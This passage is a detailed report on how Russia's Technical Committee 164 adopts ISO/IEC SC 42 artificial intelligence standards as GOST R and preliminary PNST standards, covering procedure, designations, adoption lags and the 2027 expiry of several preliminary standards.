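# Russia's adoption of the ISO/IEC standards on artificial intelligence through Technical Committee 164

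## TC 164, its international counterpart and the kinds of Russian standard

Technical Committee 164 "Artificial Intelligence" (TC 164, in Russian ТК 164) prepares Russia's national standards on artificial intelligence, which set common terms, methods or requirements for organisations. Some of these standards are original, and others are Russian versions of standards that an international subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, wrote first. Rosstandart, the Federal Agency for Technical Regulation and Metrology, set up TC 164 in 2019 and approves the national standards the committee proposes.

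### SC 42 and its standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a worldwide federation of national standards bodies. Its technical committees draft its standards, and any member body interested in a committee's subject has the right to be represented on it, according to the foreword of ISO's *Geographic information* (2008). The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) does similar work for electrical technology. The two run a joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, which divides its field among numbered subcommittees.

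SC 42 is the subcommittee for AI. At a plenary in Vladivostok in October 2017, JTC 1 resolved to establish it, and it first met in April 2018. SC 42 writes AI standards and advises other ISO and IEC committees that develop AI applications (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs the secretariat, and Wael Diab is chair until the end of 2027, according to ISO. An early membership list from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 has 14 observers and 22 participating members, which vote on drafts. Russia was one of the participating members. By December 2022 the subcommittee had 52 national bodies, according to ANSI's *Speaking the same AI language starts with standardization* (2022).

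Four of SC 42's standards form a general layer, in that they apply to almost any organisation and not to one industry.

ISO/IEC 22989, published in July 2022, defines AI terms and explains the field's main concepts. ISO (2022) describes it as a basis for other standards and a common vocabulary for people who approach AI from different perspectives. In April 2023, SC 42 asked ISO to make the standard available free of charge because it considered it fundamental.

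ISO/IEC 23053 provides a framework for describing a generic AI system that uses machine learning, deriving its behaviour from data instead of hand-written rules. It names the system's components and explains what each one does.

ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, is guidance on managing AI risks for organisations that develop, produce, deploy or use AI. It helps them make risk management part of their ordinary activities, and each can adapt it to its own circumstances (ISO, 2023). Because it is guidance, auditors cannot certify organisations against it.

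ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, which ISO (2023) defines as the connected policies, objectives and processes through which it develops, provides or uses AI responsibly. The standard follows the Plan-Do-Check-Act cycle used in other management standards, in which the organisation sets a policy, carries it out, checks the results and corrects what went wrong. An outside body can audit a company against these requirements and issue a certificate, which would attest to how the company runs its AI work, not to the quality of any one model. In late 2022 SC 42 agreed to ballot a further standard for the bodies that do such auditing.

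### What a national body does with these texts

Publication by ISO and IEC does not in itself give any of these documents legal force in a country. The national standards body sends experts to the drafting groups, casts the country's vote, and then decides whether to issue a national version, unchanged or modified. A national committee that follows an international one in this way is called its mirror committee. For example, the Institute of the Information Society, a member of TC 164, recently made its own Russian translation of ISO/IEC 42005, on assessing the impact of AI systems. It developed a national standard from the translation, which TC 164 then submitted.

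Rosstandart is the national body for Russia. International membership lists call it "GOST R", which is also the prefix of Russian national standards. Its powers come from federal law No. 162-FZ of 29 June 2015, which Стандартинформ's *О стандартизации в Российской Федерации* (2021) prints with amendments up to 30 December 2020. Under article 9, Rosstandart represents Russia in international standards organisations and decides, based on the economy's needs, when a national standard should build on an international one. Article 15 makes the international text the default basis for a new national standard. The exceptions are wide. They cover climate, geography, technical or technological differences, "other grounds", and cases where Russia opposed the international text during its approval.

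Russia is still a member of both ISO and IEC, according to the Russian Standardization Institute, which also describes the country as a founder of ISO through the Soviet Union. SC 42 had planned to hold its October 2021 plenary in St Petersburg, but the meeting moved online because of the pandemic. In August 2026 Rosstandart proposed a new international standard on the use of AI in metrology, the science of measurement, at a meeting of the relevant ISO subcommittee, according to ПРАЙМ's *Росстандарт выступил с инициативой по ИИ в метрологии* (2026).

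### The founding and structure of TC 164

Rosstandart created TC 164 by order No. 1732 of 25 July 2019, and the committee first met on 6 August. The slides from that meeting, ТК 164's *Технический комитет по стандартизации ТК164 «Искусственный интеллект»* (2019), set out its mandate. Sergey Garbuk, then at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, became chairman, and RVC, a state-owned venture company, took on the secretariat. TC 164 received a vote and the role of permanent national body in SC 42, with a pool of 52 experts for SC 42's projects. It also had to coordinate with nine other Russian committees, on subjects from cryptography to health informatics.

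The founders wanted a committee because they thought missing standards were hindering the use of AI. Users did not trust the systems, developers lacked common data formats, and there was no standard procedure for comparing AI systems with each other or with skilled human operators. This last problem influenced much of the early programme. ТК 164 called a system trustworthy if, with a given probability under all its conditions of use, it performed its task above a set threshold (for instance, no worse than a qualified person) and created no unacceptable dangers. Seven years later, in Российская газета's *Глава Росстандарта Шалаев* (2026), Rosstandart's head, Anton Shalaev, similarly said that the agency standardises methods of testing AI, not the technologies themselves.

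TC 164 modelled its first working groups on those of SC 42, though the copy was not exact.

| SC 42 working group, 2019 | TC 164 working group, 2019 | What became of the Russian group |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundational standards | 1. Foundational standards | Ended in 2022 |
| 2. Big data | 2. Big data | Subcommittee 02 "Data" from 2020 |
| 3. Trustworthiness | 3. Quality of AI systems | Ended in 2022 |
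| 4. Use cases and applications | 4. Applied AI technologies | Ended in 2022 |
| 5. Computational approaches and characteristics of AI systems | 5. AI technologies in education | Ended in 2022 |

TC 164's structure differs most clearly from SC 42's in the fifth group, which TC 164 devoted to education instead of computational methods. TC 164 still assigned this group SC 42's planned report on computational approaches, along with the school and university work.

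The committee intended from the start to replace the groups with subcommittees, but only one group became a subcommittee. Rosstandart created the "Data" subcommittee in August 2020, and TC 164 converted its big data group into it the following month. *О деятельности ПК 02 «Данные» ТК 164 и планах на 2020-2021 годы* (Хохлов, 2020) reports growth from 15 organisations and 32 experts to 37 organisations and 77 experts. SC 42 had widened the scope of its second group from big data to all data for AI in April 2020, so the two structures still matched on this subject.

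At an extraordinary meeting in March 2022, members discussed the need to bring the committee into line with GOST R 1.1-2020, the Russian standard on how technical committees work, and decided to disband the other four groups. The Institute of the Information Society's *Yuri Hohlov and Valentin Padzhev participated in the IV extraordinary meeting* lists the remaining subcommittees as health care, data and transport. The health care and transport subcommittees covered industries, for which SC 42 had no equivalent group in 2019. Meanwhile, special working groups for health care, transport and education were planning standards for those sectors.

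### Membership, workload and the interstate committee

TC 164 had 63 member organisations at the end of 2022, according to the Institute of the Information Society's *IIS took an active part in the work of the Technical committee* (2023). Universities did much of the drafting, and companies such as Yandex also contributed. The federal budget paid for 46 of the 54 draft standards that members developed that year. Of these, seven built on international standards, 17 were original documents and 22 dealt with measuring quality with test data sets. Following SC 42 was a small part of the publicly funded drafting in 2022, although Russian experts also worked on 23 of SC 42's own drafts that year.

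Garbuk still chaired the committee in December 2025. By then he was also acting director of VINITI, the Russian Academy of Sciences' scientific information institute, according to the Institute of the Information Society's notice *Yuri Hohlov presented a paper at the XIV International Scientific Conference*. The notice does not mention a secretariat, and RVC's tenure as secretariat is certain only for the early years.

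His title now covers two committees, because TC 164 also acts as Interstate Technical Committee 566 (ITC 566), which handles AI standards for the Commonwealth of Independent States. It used the double name when it organised a session at the 2025 International Technology Congress. Belarus is an active member of ITC 566. Aleksandr Burak, first deputy chairman of the Belarusian standards agency, said in Radio Belarus' *Belarus to introduce 20-25 new AI standards in 2026* (2026) that the interstate work had already settled terms and definitions. He said members were preparing standards on assessing the quality of AI systems and on AI life-cycle processes, the latter from an international text. Belarus is only an observer in SC 42, so the interstate committee gives it a more active role on such texts than SC 42 does.

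### GOST R and PNST

Rosstandart approves two kinds of national document that matter for AI. A national standard, or GOST R, stays in force until Rosstandart replaces or cancels it. A preliminary national standard, or PNST, is valid for at most three years. Under article 2 of law 162-FZ, its purpose is to gather experience with the standard in use, which may later lead to a full national standard.

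TC 164 must also reach consensus before it proposes a GOST R, whereas a PNST needs only a simple majority of members, with a tied vote counting in favour. The majority can turn a draft GOST R into a PNST if it wants to introduce research results quickly, harmonise Russian standards with international or foreign ones, or try out requirements for a new technology. If the committee cannot reach consensus on a GOST R, it must propose either rejecting the draft or making it a PNST. Readers therefore cannot tell from the PNST label alone whether a text was experimental, urgent or disputed.

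At least ninety days before a PNST expires, Rosstandart or the developer sends the committee an assessment of how it has worked in practice. If the committee reaches consensus, it can then propose a GOST R; otherwise it proposes cancellation. Article 25, in Стандартинформ's edition, has no provision for renewing the term, so a PNST lapses if it isn't converted in time. This affects much of the Russian programme, since the committee had 43 GOST R and 33 PNST in March 2024, according to slides for an event at Moscow State University, МГУ (2024).

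Since the amendments of December 2020, a technical committee can also approve one type of document itself, the technical specification or report. These documents are used to introduce innovations faster, and registering them with the state standards collection is optional.

### When a voluntary standard becomes binding

GOST R and PNST standards are voluntary by default, so a Russian company may build and sell an AI system without following any of TC 164's documents unless another legal act or a commitment requires it to.

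A company can make a national standard binding on itself. Under article 26 of law 162-FZ, a manufacturer or service provider that publicly declares conformity with a national standard must comply with it. Putting the standard's number on a label or in a user manual counts as such a declaration. A supplier that agrees in a contract to build a system to a particular GOST R likewise has an obligation to its customer to do so.

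Public procurement can make an otherwise optional standard binding on a supplier. The Russian Standardization Institute describes amendments to two procurement laws, one for state and municipal purchases and one for purchases by certain legal entities, which apply the standardisation legislation to how buyers describe what they want. If a hospital's tender for diagnostic software specifies a GOST R, the winning bidder has to meet it.

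More generally, article 27 lets regulators cite national standards in legal acts. The citation must give the standard's name, number, dates of approval and entry into force, and the relevant clauses or sections. Rosstandart must warn the government and the agency concerned at least a year before amending or cancelling a cited standard.

Standards are generally voluntary, but Article 4 makes them mandatory for defence products under state orders, products that protect state secrets or other restricted information, and nuclear safety. It also makes a government list of documents on road traffic safety mandatory. The defence exception has some bearing on AI because in 2019 TC 164 named the State Armaments Programme among the state programmes it would work with.

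Under part 3 of article 26, the duty created by a public declaration applies to national standards. Article 27 covers national standards and technical reference books, which describe the technologies and equipment of a given field. Neither provision mentions preliminary standards (PNSTs), which the law defines separately from national ones. On a literal reading, a company's public claim to follow a PNST does not trigger the duty in article 26, and article 27 gives a regulator no basis for citing one. A contract can still make a PNST binding on the parties who choose it.

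## How an ISO/IEC text becomes a Russian standard

An ISO/IEC standard goes through the same Russian procedure as one that TC 164's members write from scratch. A member organisation proposes and translates it, the public comments on the draft, the committee reviews it, and Rosstandart approves it and sets its effective date. Law 162-FZ specifies this sequence and most of the deadlines. The detailed rules are in two Russian standards, GOST R 1.2-2020 for national standards and GOST R 1.16 for preliminary ones.

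### Planning and money

Rosstandart draws up the national standardisation programme, which lists the documents to be developed. Any participant in standardisation work may propose additions. According to the Institute of the Information Society (IIS), AI also had its own longer-term programme for 2021–2024, with sections ranging from data and quality to road transport and construction.

A programme entry gives a standard's timetable and its planned relationship to any international text. Rosstandart's *Выдержка из Программы национальной стандартизации (ПНС) на 2024 год* (2023), an extract for the committee on libraries and documentation, lists a revision of the country codes standard. The first draft was due in September 2022, the final draft in June 2023 and approval in May 2024, so the project spanned three annual programmes. The entry describes the new text as a modified version of ISO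 3166-1:2020.

The federal budget pays for drafting and reviewing the documents in the programme. Under article 33 of the law, organisations and individuals can also pay for a draft in the national programme or in a longer-term one. Yandex, the Higher School of Economics and Omsk State University were among those that did so for TC 164 in 2022. A project with neither federal money nor a sponsor stalls at this point.

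### Translation

The developer, as the law calls the organisation that prepares the draft, usually also translates the text. For TC 164 the developer has often been IIS, sometimes with a university. The state catalogue lists IIS as the sole developer of the Russian version of ISO/IEC 23053, the machine learning framework. IIS worked with Lomonosov Moscow State University's centre for the digital economy on the terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989, and with Volgograd State University on ISO/IEC 12792, which covers transparency. The Higher School of Economics also drafted standards for TC 164 in 2022, but it is unclear which were translations.

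According to many notices of these standards, the developer worked from its "own Russian translation". The phrase identifies the translator but does not indicate how closely the Russian standard follows the original. It is also used outside AI, as in the foreword of GOST R 7.0.99-2018, a standard on writing abstracts, where it refers to a translation by VINITI and two large state libraries.

Russian is one of ISO's three official languages, but ISO publishes only some of its standards in Russian. The Serbian catalogue, for example, offers ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) only in English and French. When a Russian developer makes its own translation, the Russian committee and Rosstandart are responsible for the wording. ISO does not check it, so a reader who doubts a Russian term has to check it against the English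 text.

Rosstandart also keeps certified Russian translations of international standards in a state collection, the Federal Information Fund of Standards. Such a translation does not make the international standard a Russian national standard.

Translators can start before the international standard is published. In 2020 Moscow State University and IIS prepared a first Russian draft of a technical report on big data architecture, ISO/IEC TR 20547-1, while the original was still at the proof stage. They planned to have the draft discussed from October to mid-December. Starting from a proof saves months, but the developer must check the draft against the published edition.

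Patents can be an obstacle at the drafting stage. According to the World Intellectual Property Organization's *SEP-related Legislative and Policy Measures Adopted by Member States*, GOST R 1.2-2020 requires developers to disclose any patents they know the standard uses, and allows them to include patented material only if the holder has agreed to license it free of charge. ISO and IEC are less strict, because they also accept patents whose holders promise to license them on reasonable terms for a fee. An international text that depends on such a patent could not become a GOST R unchanged. The problem is unlikely to arise for a vocabulary or a management standard, but it could for a standard that specifies a data format or an algorithm.

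### Public comment and the committee's review

The developer of a GOST R first notifies TC 164 that it is preparing a draft, and TC 164 passes the notice to Rosstandart, which posts it online. The notice must list the provisions of the draft that differ from the corresponding international standards, so outsiders can see proposed Russian changes before they are approved.

Notices can also include the type of adoption. In a list of 61 drafts that opened for comment in March 2021, the Russian Standardization Institute marked one environmental standard as "Identical (IDT)" to its ISO source.

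A faulty notice can cause the first delay. RST's *Draft national standard* (2016) describes the 2016 procedure, under which Rosstandart had ten days to return a notice that did not meet the requirements. At that time developers sent notices straight to Rosstandart. The amendments of December 2020 introduced the route through the technical committee.

The developer then collects comments, records how it dealt with each one, revises the draft and sends everything to TC 164. The committee checks whether the draft's terminology agrees with Russian law, whether the draft conforms to the basic national standards and how the developer handled the comments. A simple majority of members can propose rejection, but only on grounds listed in the law, such as a breach of procedure, a conflict with legislation or a justified complaint from an interested party. A tied vote counts as a vote to reject.

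A GOST R requires consensus, and Rosstandart issued separate rules in 2016 for reaching it. A member who doubts that the committee reached consensus has seven days to complain to Rosstandart, so a minority can delay a translated text.

The procedure for a PNST is slightly different. The developer sends the draft straight to Rosstandart, with reasons for issuing a preliminary standard and a list of the existing national documents the draft departs from. Rosstandart posts the draft itself, not just a notice, and forwards it to TC 164. Articles 24 and 25 set the time limits.

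| Stage | GOST R | PNST |
|---|---|---|
| Rosstandart posts the notice or draft | Within 7 days | Within 7 days |
| The public comments | At least 60 days | At least 60 days |
| TC 164 reviews the draft | Up to 90 days after receiving it | Up to 60 days after comments close |
| TC 164 sends its proposal to Rosstandart | Within 7 days | Within 7 days |
| Rosstandart decides | Within 30 days | Within 30 days |

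If the comment period lasts the minimum 60 days and each body takes all the time it is allowed, these stages add up to 194 days for a GOST R and 164 for a PNST. The law sets no time limit for translating a text or, for a GOST R, revising it after the comments, so these are the steps where a slow developer can delay a project the most.

### Approval, publication and entry into force

Rosstandart can approve the draft as a GOST R, approve it as a PNST, or reject it. If TC 164 did not review the draft properly, Rosstandart sends it back, and the committee has up to 30 days to review it again. A developer can challenge a rejection in court only after appealing to a special commission.

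Rosstandart approves a standard by issuing an order, which also sets the date the standard takes effect. It must announce its decision online within seven days. The standard is officially published when Rosstandart first posts the text on its website as a signed electronic document. The catalogue record for the Russian version of ISO/IEC 22989 shows the usual sequence, with a Rosstandart order of 28 October 2024, an edition dated 19 November and entry into force on 1 January 2025.

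Russian law guarantees free online access to national standards that legal acts cite, but Rosstandart may charge private readers for copies of the others. State libraries receive national standards so that visitors can read them for free.

### Identical and modified texts

ISO/IEC Guide 21-1, the two organisations' guide to adopting their standards, distinguishes three degrees of correspondence between a national text and an international one.

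An identical text (IDT) has the same technical content and structure as the original, in the same words or in translation. The national body may make small editorial changes, such as correcting misprints or adding an explanatory annex. Anything that complies with the international standard also complies with the national one, and vice versa.

A modified text (MOD) contains technical or structural changes, which the national body must identify and explain. Readers should still be able to compare it with the original easily. A company that complies with a modified standard cannot assume that it also complies with the original.

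A national text that differs from the international one without clearly identifying the changes is "not equivalent" (NEQ), and the guide does not count it as an adoption.

Russia uses the same categories. GOST R 1.7-2014 governs the layout and numbering of national standards based on international ones. The foreword of a Russian standard normally gives its degree of correspondence to the international standard and, for a modified text, describes the changes.

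### How to read a designation

A standard's full designation usually shows the form of adoption. What matters is where the international number stands.

The designation "GOST R ISO/IEC 42001" has the international number directly after the Russian prefix and no separate Russian number, which is the usual form for a text identical to the international one. A full citation ends with the year of the Russian standard, not the international edition. For example, GOST R ISO/IEC 20000-1-2021, on managing IT services, is the Russian version of a 2018 international standard.

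In "GOST R 71476-2024 (ISO/IEC 22989:2022)", 71476 is the Russian number and 2024 is the year Rosstandart approved the standard. The parentheses contain the international source and its year, and they mark the Russian text as modified. The cover of GOST 7.11-2004, an older standard on abbreviating words in bibliographies, has both "(ISO 832:1994)" under its number and "(MOD)", the code for a modified text, under its title.

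In "PNST 838-2023/ISO/IEC 23053:2022", the slash after "2023" separates the Russian number from the international one and shows that the two texts are identical. The prefix "PNST" shows that the standard is temporary, not how closely it follows its source. Full national standards can also take the slash form, as in GOST R 7.0.15-2013/ISO 15924:2004, on codes for the names of scripts.

The state catalogue labels how each of the last two AI standards relates to its ISO/IEC source. It lists PNST 838-2023 as an "authentic text" with ISO/IEC 23053:2022, which here means that the Russian document reproduces the international one, not that ISO approved the translation. It lists GOST R 71476-2024 as "contains requirements" of ISO/IEC 22989:2022, a looser description, since a document can contain another's requirements and add to them, drop some or reword them. A reader can't tell from this label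 how much the developers changed and still needs the foreword.

The references in the two records differ in a similar way. PNST 838-2023 refers to ISO/IEC 22989 by its international number, as an identical text would, while GOST R 71476-2024 refers to a Russian standard, GOST R ISO/IEC 20000-1-2021.

People often shorten these designations by leaving out the international number. The catalogue's own headings also omit it, as in "GOST R 71476-2024" and "PNST 838-2023", and give it only in a separate field for the full designation. A reader can't tell from the short form whether the standard is identical to an international text, a modified version of one, or an original Russian standard.

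### From ISO/IEC 12792 to GOST R 72515-2026

ISO/IEC 12792, the transparency standard, is a recent example of the whole process. It sorts the information that people may need about an AI system into a common scheme, covering the system's context, the system as a whole, its models and its datasets. A customer could use it to ask a supplier for specific facts about training data, and an auditor could use it to check what a company has disclosed. ISO/IEC (2025) list SC 42 as the responsible committee.

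ISO and IEC published the standard on 11 November 2025. Volgograd State University and IIS prepared the Russian version from their own translation, and TC 164 submitted it to Rosstandart, according to the Institute of the Information Society's *National standard GOST R 72515-2026, prepared by Volgograd State University and IIS* (2026). The Russian text was on Rosstandart's website by 10 March 2026, 119 days after the international publication. It took effect on 1 May 2026, 171 days after that publication.

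The exact date of approval is not known. If Rosstandart approved the standard in 2026, as the year in its designation indicates, it did so between 1 January and 10 March, and the adoption lag was between 51 and 119 days.

That is fast for a procedure that can take 194 days, not counting translation. Public comment alone takes at least 60 days, so Rosstandart must have posted the notice by about 9 January, and probably well before that to leave time for the committee's review. Volgograd State University and IIS may well have started from a late draft of the international text, as Moscow State University and IIS did in 2020. Otherwise they had less than two months after publication to translate the standard and announce the Russian draft.

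It is less clear whether GOST R 72515-2026 is identical or modified. Its number rules out the prefix form, "GOST R ISO/IEC 12792", but IIS gives only the short designation, and "own Russian translation" does not settle the question. GOST R 72514-2026, a companion standard that IIS prepared from ISO/IEC 42005 with the same date of entry into force, offers a hint. The Institute of the Information Society's *National standard GOST R 72514-2026, prepared by IIS, has been published* (2026) includes the standard's table of contents. One appendix explains how to use the standard with "GOST R ISO/IEC 42001", the Russian version of the management standard, while the next refers to ISO/IEC 23894 by its international number. Replacing an international reference with a Russian one is more typical of a modified text, but confirming this for either standard would require its full designation or foreword.

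## Which standards were adopted, in what form and how fast

Rosstandart approved GOST R 72515-2026 within four months of the source document's publication, making it one of the faster adoptions. The Russian vocabulary standard took more than two years, while Rosstandart approved three other documents before ISO and IEC published the originals.

Between November 2023 and March 2026, Rosstandart approved Russian versions of at least 16 SC 42 texts. Eight are preliminary standards (PNST) from 2023, and eight are national standards (GOST R), six from 2024 and two from 2026. TC 164's documents also refer to a Russian version of the management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, but its approval date is unknown.

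The lag in the table is a range if only a year is given for the international text or if the Russian approval date is approximate. In April 2025, the state catalogue listed all the 2023 and 2024 documents as in force. The table omits TC 164's earlier work, such as its big data drafts of 2020.

| International text | Russian version | Form | Approved | Lag | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25059, quality model (June 2023) | PNST 842-2023 | Modified | 7 November 2023 | 4–5 months | Ends 1 January 2027 |
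| TR 24027, bias (2021) | PNST 839-2023 | Modified | 10 November 2023 | 22–34 months | Ends 1 January 2027 |
| 23053, machine learning framework (2022) | PNST 838-2023 | Identical | 15 November 2023 | 10–22 months | Ends 1 January 2027 |
| 38507, governance (2022) | PNST 843-2023 | Modified | 15 November 2023 | 10–22 months | Ends 1 January 2027 |
| CD TS 8200, controllability (draft) | PNST 837-2023 | Identical to the draft | 15 November 2023 | Approved before final text | Ends 1 January 2027 |
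| TS 4213, classification (2022) | PNST 835-2023 | Modified | 16 November 2023 | 10–22 months | Ends 1 January 2027 |
| TR 24368, ethics (August 2022) | PNST 840-2023 | Modified | 16 November 2023 | 15 months | Ends 1 January 2027 |
| DTR 5469, functional safety (draft) | PNST 836-2023 | Modified | 29 November 2023 | Approved before final text | Ends 1 January 2027 |
| 22989, terminology (July 2022) | GOST R 71476-2024 | Modified | 28 October 2024 | 27 months | In force, April 2025 |
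| 5338, life cycle (2023) | GOST R 71539-2024 | Modified | 28 October 2024 | 10–22 months | In force, April 2025 |
| 5392, knowledge engineering (2024) | GOST R 71540-2024 | Modified | 28 October 2024 | Under 10 months | In force, April 2025 |
| 5259-1, data quality terms (July 2024) | GOST R 71484.1-2024 | Modified | 28 October 2024 | 3–4 months | In force, April 2025 |
| 5259-2, data quality measures (4 November 2024) | GOST R 71484.2-2024 | Modified | 28 October 2024 | Approved 7 days before publication | In force, April 2025 |
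| 5259-3, data quality management (July 2024) | GOST R 71484.3-2024 | Modified | 28 October 2024 | 3–4 months | In force, April 2025 |
| 42005, impact assessment (May 2025) | GOST R 72514-2026 | Unconfirmed | January–March 2026 | 7–10 months | In force from 1 May 2026 |
| 12792, transparency (November 2025) | GOST R 72515-2026 | Unconfirmed | January–March 2026 | 2–4 months | In force from 1 May 2026 |
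| 42001, management system (December 2023) | GOST R ISO/IEC 42001 | Identical, judging by its number | Unknown | Unknown | Cited in March 2026 |
| 23894, risk management (February 2023) | None known | – | – | – | – |

Twelve of the 14 documents from 2023 and 2024 are modified versions of ISO/IEC texts. The other two are identical versions, but both are preliminary standards, and one reproduces a draft.

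### Terminology and machine learning

ISO published the vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, in July 2022. The catalogue record, Rosstandart's *ГОСТ Р 71476-2024* (2024), dates the order adopting it in Russia to 28 October 2024, 27 months later. (GOST R appears in the records as ГОСТ Р, and PNST as ПНСТ.) The formal stages probably took only about six of those 27 months. Most of the remaining time probably went on translation and revision, or passed before the work started.

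Russia adopted the machine learning framework, ISO/IEC 23053, almost a year before the vocabulary it relies on, ISO/IEC 22989. The Russian version of the framework, Rosstandart's *ПНСТ 838-2023* (2023), lists the vocabulary as a normative reference, meaning that readers need it to apply the standard. Throughout 2024, Russian developers could read the framework in Russian as an official standard but had to look up its basic terms in the international vocabulary.

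GOST R 71476-2024 has provided Russian definitions since 1 January 2025. However, PNST 838 refers to the original vocabulary, and the Russian one is a modified version, so readers still have to check whether a definition is the same in both.

### The management standard

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 on 18 December 2023. The Russian version, GOST R ISO/IEC 42001, is the only adoption covered here with the "GOST R ISO/IEC" label, which suggests that it is identical to the original.

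The earliest known mention of the management standard, GOST R ISO/IEC 42001, is in Rosstandart's *ГОСТ Р 71484.3-2024* (2024), the record for the standard on managing data quality, which was approved on 28 October 2024. The record includes the management standard among its references, without a year. The same list omits the year for the vocabulary and two other parts of the data quality series, all of which Rosstandart approved that day. Rosstandart may have approved the management standard at about the same time, which would make the lag about ten months, or the developers may have cited it while it was still in preparation.

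ISO's catalogue does not offer ISO/IEC 42001 in Russian, but Russian companies can still seek certification against the original. In July 2025 Yandex became the first company in Russia to obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, according to www1.ru's *Russian Artificial Intelligence Meets Global Safety and Ethics Standards* (2025). The auditor was TÜV AUSTRIA Standards & Compliance.

### Risk management and impact assessment

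ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on managing AI risks, has no known Russian version. ISO (2023) published it in English and French on 6 February 2023. The best evidence that Russia has not adopted it as a full national standard is GOST R 72514-2026, on impact assessment, which cites it only by its international number. The developers of that standard cited the management standard by its Russian number, and would probably have done the same for the risk guidance if it had one.

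An earlier preliminary standard, possibly PNST 776-2022, may have been based on a draft of ISO/IEC 23894, but this is unconfirmed. If it existed, its three-year term has probably ended. Rosstandart has approved a standard on risk management for medical AI, *ГОСТ Р 71737-2024* (2024), but it covers only that industry and its designation includes no ISO/IEC source.

Russia adopted GOST R 72514-2026 more quickly. ISO (2025) published the original, ISO/IEC 42005, in late May 2025, and the Russian text was on Rosstandart's website by 16 March 2026. The standard covers when and how an organisation should assess an AI system's effects on individuals and social groups, and how to document the results. Its appendices include a classification of harms and benefits and a sample assessment template.

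People involved with TC 164 had long been following ISO/IEC 42005. The МГУ slides of March 2024 included the timetable for its draft, which was out for a vote until 25 April. At the time, SC 42 planned to publish the standard in December 2024, but it came out about six months late.

### The preliminary standards of 2023

Between 7 and 29 November 2023, Rosstandart approved nine preliminary standards in the range PNST 835 to PNST 844. All nine took effect on 1 January 2024, and eight of them build on SC 42 texts. The subject and source of PNST 841, the one other number in that range, are unknown.

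Two of the eight cover how to measure AI systems. Rosstandart's *ПНСТ 835-2023* (2023) sets out a method for evaluating models that sort items into classes, such as medical scans with and without signs of disease. The quality model in Rosstandart's *ПНСТ 842-2023* (2023) provides terms for specifying and assessing an AI system's quality, so that a buyer and a supplier can agree on what to measure.

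Rosstandart's *ПНСТ 839-2023* (2023) describes ways to measure bias from data collection through to use. Rosstandart's *ПНСТ 840-2023* (2023) surveys ethical and social concerns without promoting any particular set of values. Rosstandart's *ПНСТ 843-2023* (2023), on overseeing an organisation's use of AI, is mainly for boards and senior managers.

The ISO/IEC documents on bias and ethics are technical reports, which give information but set no requirements. Russia adopted them as preliminary standards, although TC 164 could in principle have issued them as technical reports.

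TC 164 evidently planned the documents as a set. The quality model, which Rosstandart approved first, on 7 November, refers to five other standards in the batch that were approved later that month. The Higher School of Economics developed five of the eight, all as modified versions. IIS developed the other three, with Moscow State University on controllability and governance.

The ninth document, Rosstandart's *ПНСТ 844-2023* (2023), sets out a method for evaluating deep learning frameworks, the software developers use to build neural networks. It compares them on criteria such as ease of use, performance and security. The record lists no ISO/IEC source, which does not rule out a source elsewhere. The same is true of two preliminary standards that Rosstandart approved on 13 December 2023, *ПНСТ 845-2023* (2023) on federated machine learning and *ПНСТ 847-2023* (2023) on the origin of big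 data.

### Two standards from unfinished drafts

The sources of PNST 836 and PNST 837 were still drafts when Rosstandart approved the Russian texts.

Rosstandart's *ПНСТ 837-2023* (2023) covers the controllability of automated systems, including whether an operator can observe a system's state and take control of it. It also addresses the resources needed to hand over control and how to handle uncertainty during the handover. The standard is based on a committee draft (CD), which national bodies are still commenting on at that stage.

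Rosstandart's *ПНСТ 836-2023* (2023) deals with functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective functions working correctly. It distinguishes three situations:

- AI is part of a safety function, such as a vision system that stops a machine when a person comes near.
- Conventional safety functions protect people from equipment that AI controls.
- Engineers use AI to design safety functions.

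It was based on a draft technical report (DTR), which comes after the committee draft and which national bodies vote on before publication.

ISO and IEC published the final versions in 2024 as ISO/IEC TS 8200:2024 and ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024. Their scopes cover the same topics as the Russian standards, but the detailed provisions may differ. The catalogue's description of PNST 837 as an "authentic text" refers to the committee draft. PNST 837 is an identical adoption of that draft, so a company that follows it might not meet the final specification. Differences between PNST 836 and the final ISO/IEC version are harder to explain, because they could come from the Russian developers or from SC 42's later editing.

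The use of drafts may reflect when the Russian work began. In 2022 TC 164's members drafted seven federally funded documents based on international standards, according to the Institute of the Information Society. If PNST 836 and 837 were among them, no final text was available yet to translate.

### The expiry on 1 January 2027

All nine preliminary standards in the batch expire on 1 January 2027, and PNST 845 and 847 expire on 1 February. Assessments of how the nine worked in practice were due by 3 October 2026. As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether TC 164 has proposed full national standards to replace any of them.

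The eight SC 42-based documents make up about a quarter of the 33 preliminary standards TC 164 had in March 2024. If all eight lapse, Russia would lose its national versions of the machine learning framework and of the texts on bias, ethics, safety and quality. Companies could still use the international originals, but a Russian contract or internal policy that names one of the eight would refer to an expired document.

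Converting only some of the batch would also cause difficulties, because the standards on classification, bias and quality all refer to PNST 838, the machine learning framework. If TC 164 kept these three but let the framework lapse, it would have to replace their references to it with references to the international text or another Russian document.

TC 164 also has to decide which edition of the quality model, ISO/IEC 25059, to use. ISO is revising the standard and issued a draft of the new edition in 2026. A GOST R based on the 2023 edition could soon be out of date, but waiting for the new one could leave a gap after 1 January. The choice is easier for the controllability and safety standards, since TC 164 can now work from the final texts.

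The expiry of the preliminary standards would affect the national standards of 2024 less, because their catalogue records list no preliminary standards among their references.

### The national standards of 2024

On 28 October 2024 Rosstandart approved the vocabulary and at least five other standards based on SC 42 texts. Moscow State University and IIS developed all six, which took effect on 1 January 2025.

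Rosstandart's *ГОСТ Р 71539-2024* (2024), based on ISO/IEC 5338, describes the processes for managing an AI system throughout its life. It adds AI-specific processes to those in existing standards for systems and software. Developers can use the ordinary software processes for any part of an AI system that is conventional software, such as a payment page.

Rosstandart's *ГОСТ Р 71540-2024* (2024) covers knowledge engineering, the work of turning knowledge into a form that an AI system can use. It defines the roles, activities and components involved, and includes a vocabulary.

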